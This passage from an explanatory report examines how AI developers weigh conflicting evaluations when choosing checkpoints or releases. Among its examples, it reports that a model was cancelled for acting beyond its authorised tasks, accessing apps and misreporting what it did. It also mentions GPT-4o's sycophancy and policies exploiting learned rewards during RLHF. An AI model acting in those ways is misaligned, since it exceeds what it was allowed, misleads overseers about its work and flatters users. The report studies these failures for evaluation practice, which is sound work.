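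OpenAI made the opposite choice in September 2026, when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The cancellation is consistent with the policy OpenAI announced after the GPT-4o episode. The decision was probably easier than in 2025, because this time the warning came from formal evaluations as well as people's impressions.

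### Published training recipes

Even detailed training reports may not explain how the developers chose their final checkpoint. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. The developers put RLHF last to limit how long the policy could exploit a learned reward. They released the checkpoint from iteration 29 of that stage, but the paper does not give the rule they used to choose it.

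During the run, they scored the policy every five steps on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests. They used the same reward model they were training against, so this tested the policy on new prompts but was not an independent evaluation. For the final results, they used a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Under this judge, RLHF raised the win rate against a reference model from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The paper does not give this judge's scores for other checkpoints, so we cannot calculate the selection regret of choosing iteration 29.

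Chang and colleagues did report disagreements when choosing training prompts. With prompts from the public dataset HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. With unfiltered prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF, coding and instruction following got worse. They rejected both and trained on a filtered version of HH-RLHF. In the final run, scores on the three benchmarks they report changed by no more than 1.3 points. They gave tests of other abilities priority over the reward, which is a reasonable way to catch damage outside the qualities RLHF is meant to improve.

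Some papers state a complete rule for selecting checkpoints. *InfoMem* (2026), on training agents to keep track of long documents, evaluates checkpoints every two steps and selects the one with the highest validation accuracy, or the earlier one if two are tied. The researchers fixed this rule before comparing methods on the benchmarks. Park and colleagues also use a fixed rule, to avoid "last-checkpoint or hand-picked bias". A fixed rule stops researchers from choosing the checkpoint that makes their method look best. But both rules use a single score, so they don't cover what to do when evaluators disagree.

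### Could the developers have known?

Meta could probably have spotted the problem with version 12 before its A/B test, because the reward model's offline win rate on internal prompts favored the old version. The team also had evidence that its reward models did poorly on new conversations. A model trained on data up to mid-October 2024 matched only 51% of the preferences from interactive chats in the November batch. Retraining with that batch raised agreement to 63%.

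OpenAI had a warning too, but it would have been harder to act on without a sycophancy test. The company could have built one in advance, since it already knew about the risk and had told its models to avoid sycophancy. The rhyming problem in Llama 2 was much less predictable. A developer could hardly write a test for every ability that training might damage, so reading a sample of responses is still worthwhile.

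In these cases, the more accurate warnings came from Meta's internal prompts and OpenAI's expert testers, which were less similar to the training reward than the other evaluations were. So when two evaluators disagree, it seems sensible to be more suspicious of the one that more closely resembles the training reward. But a few published cases can't show how often this rule would be right.

Published cases are a biased sample. The GPT-4o episode became public because users noticed the problem and complained. Companies have little reason to describe an update that worried their testers but turned out fine. If a warning stops a release, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody learns how the model would have done with ordinary users. We therefore hear about correct warnings that were ignored much more often than about false alarms.

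False alarms could be common even if testers are good at spotting bad updates. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad ones and 27 good ones, so 77% of their objections would be false alarms. Blocking all 35 would still be better than releasing them if releasing a bad update does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as holding back a good one. To estimate these rates for its own testers, a developer would need to record every objection before release and later check whether each was justified, even when the update caused no trouble.
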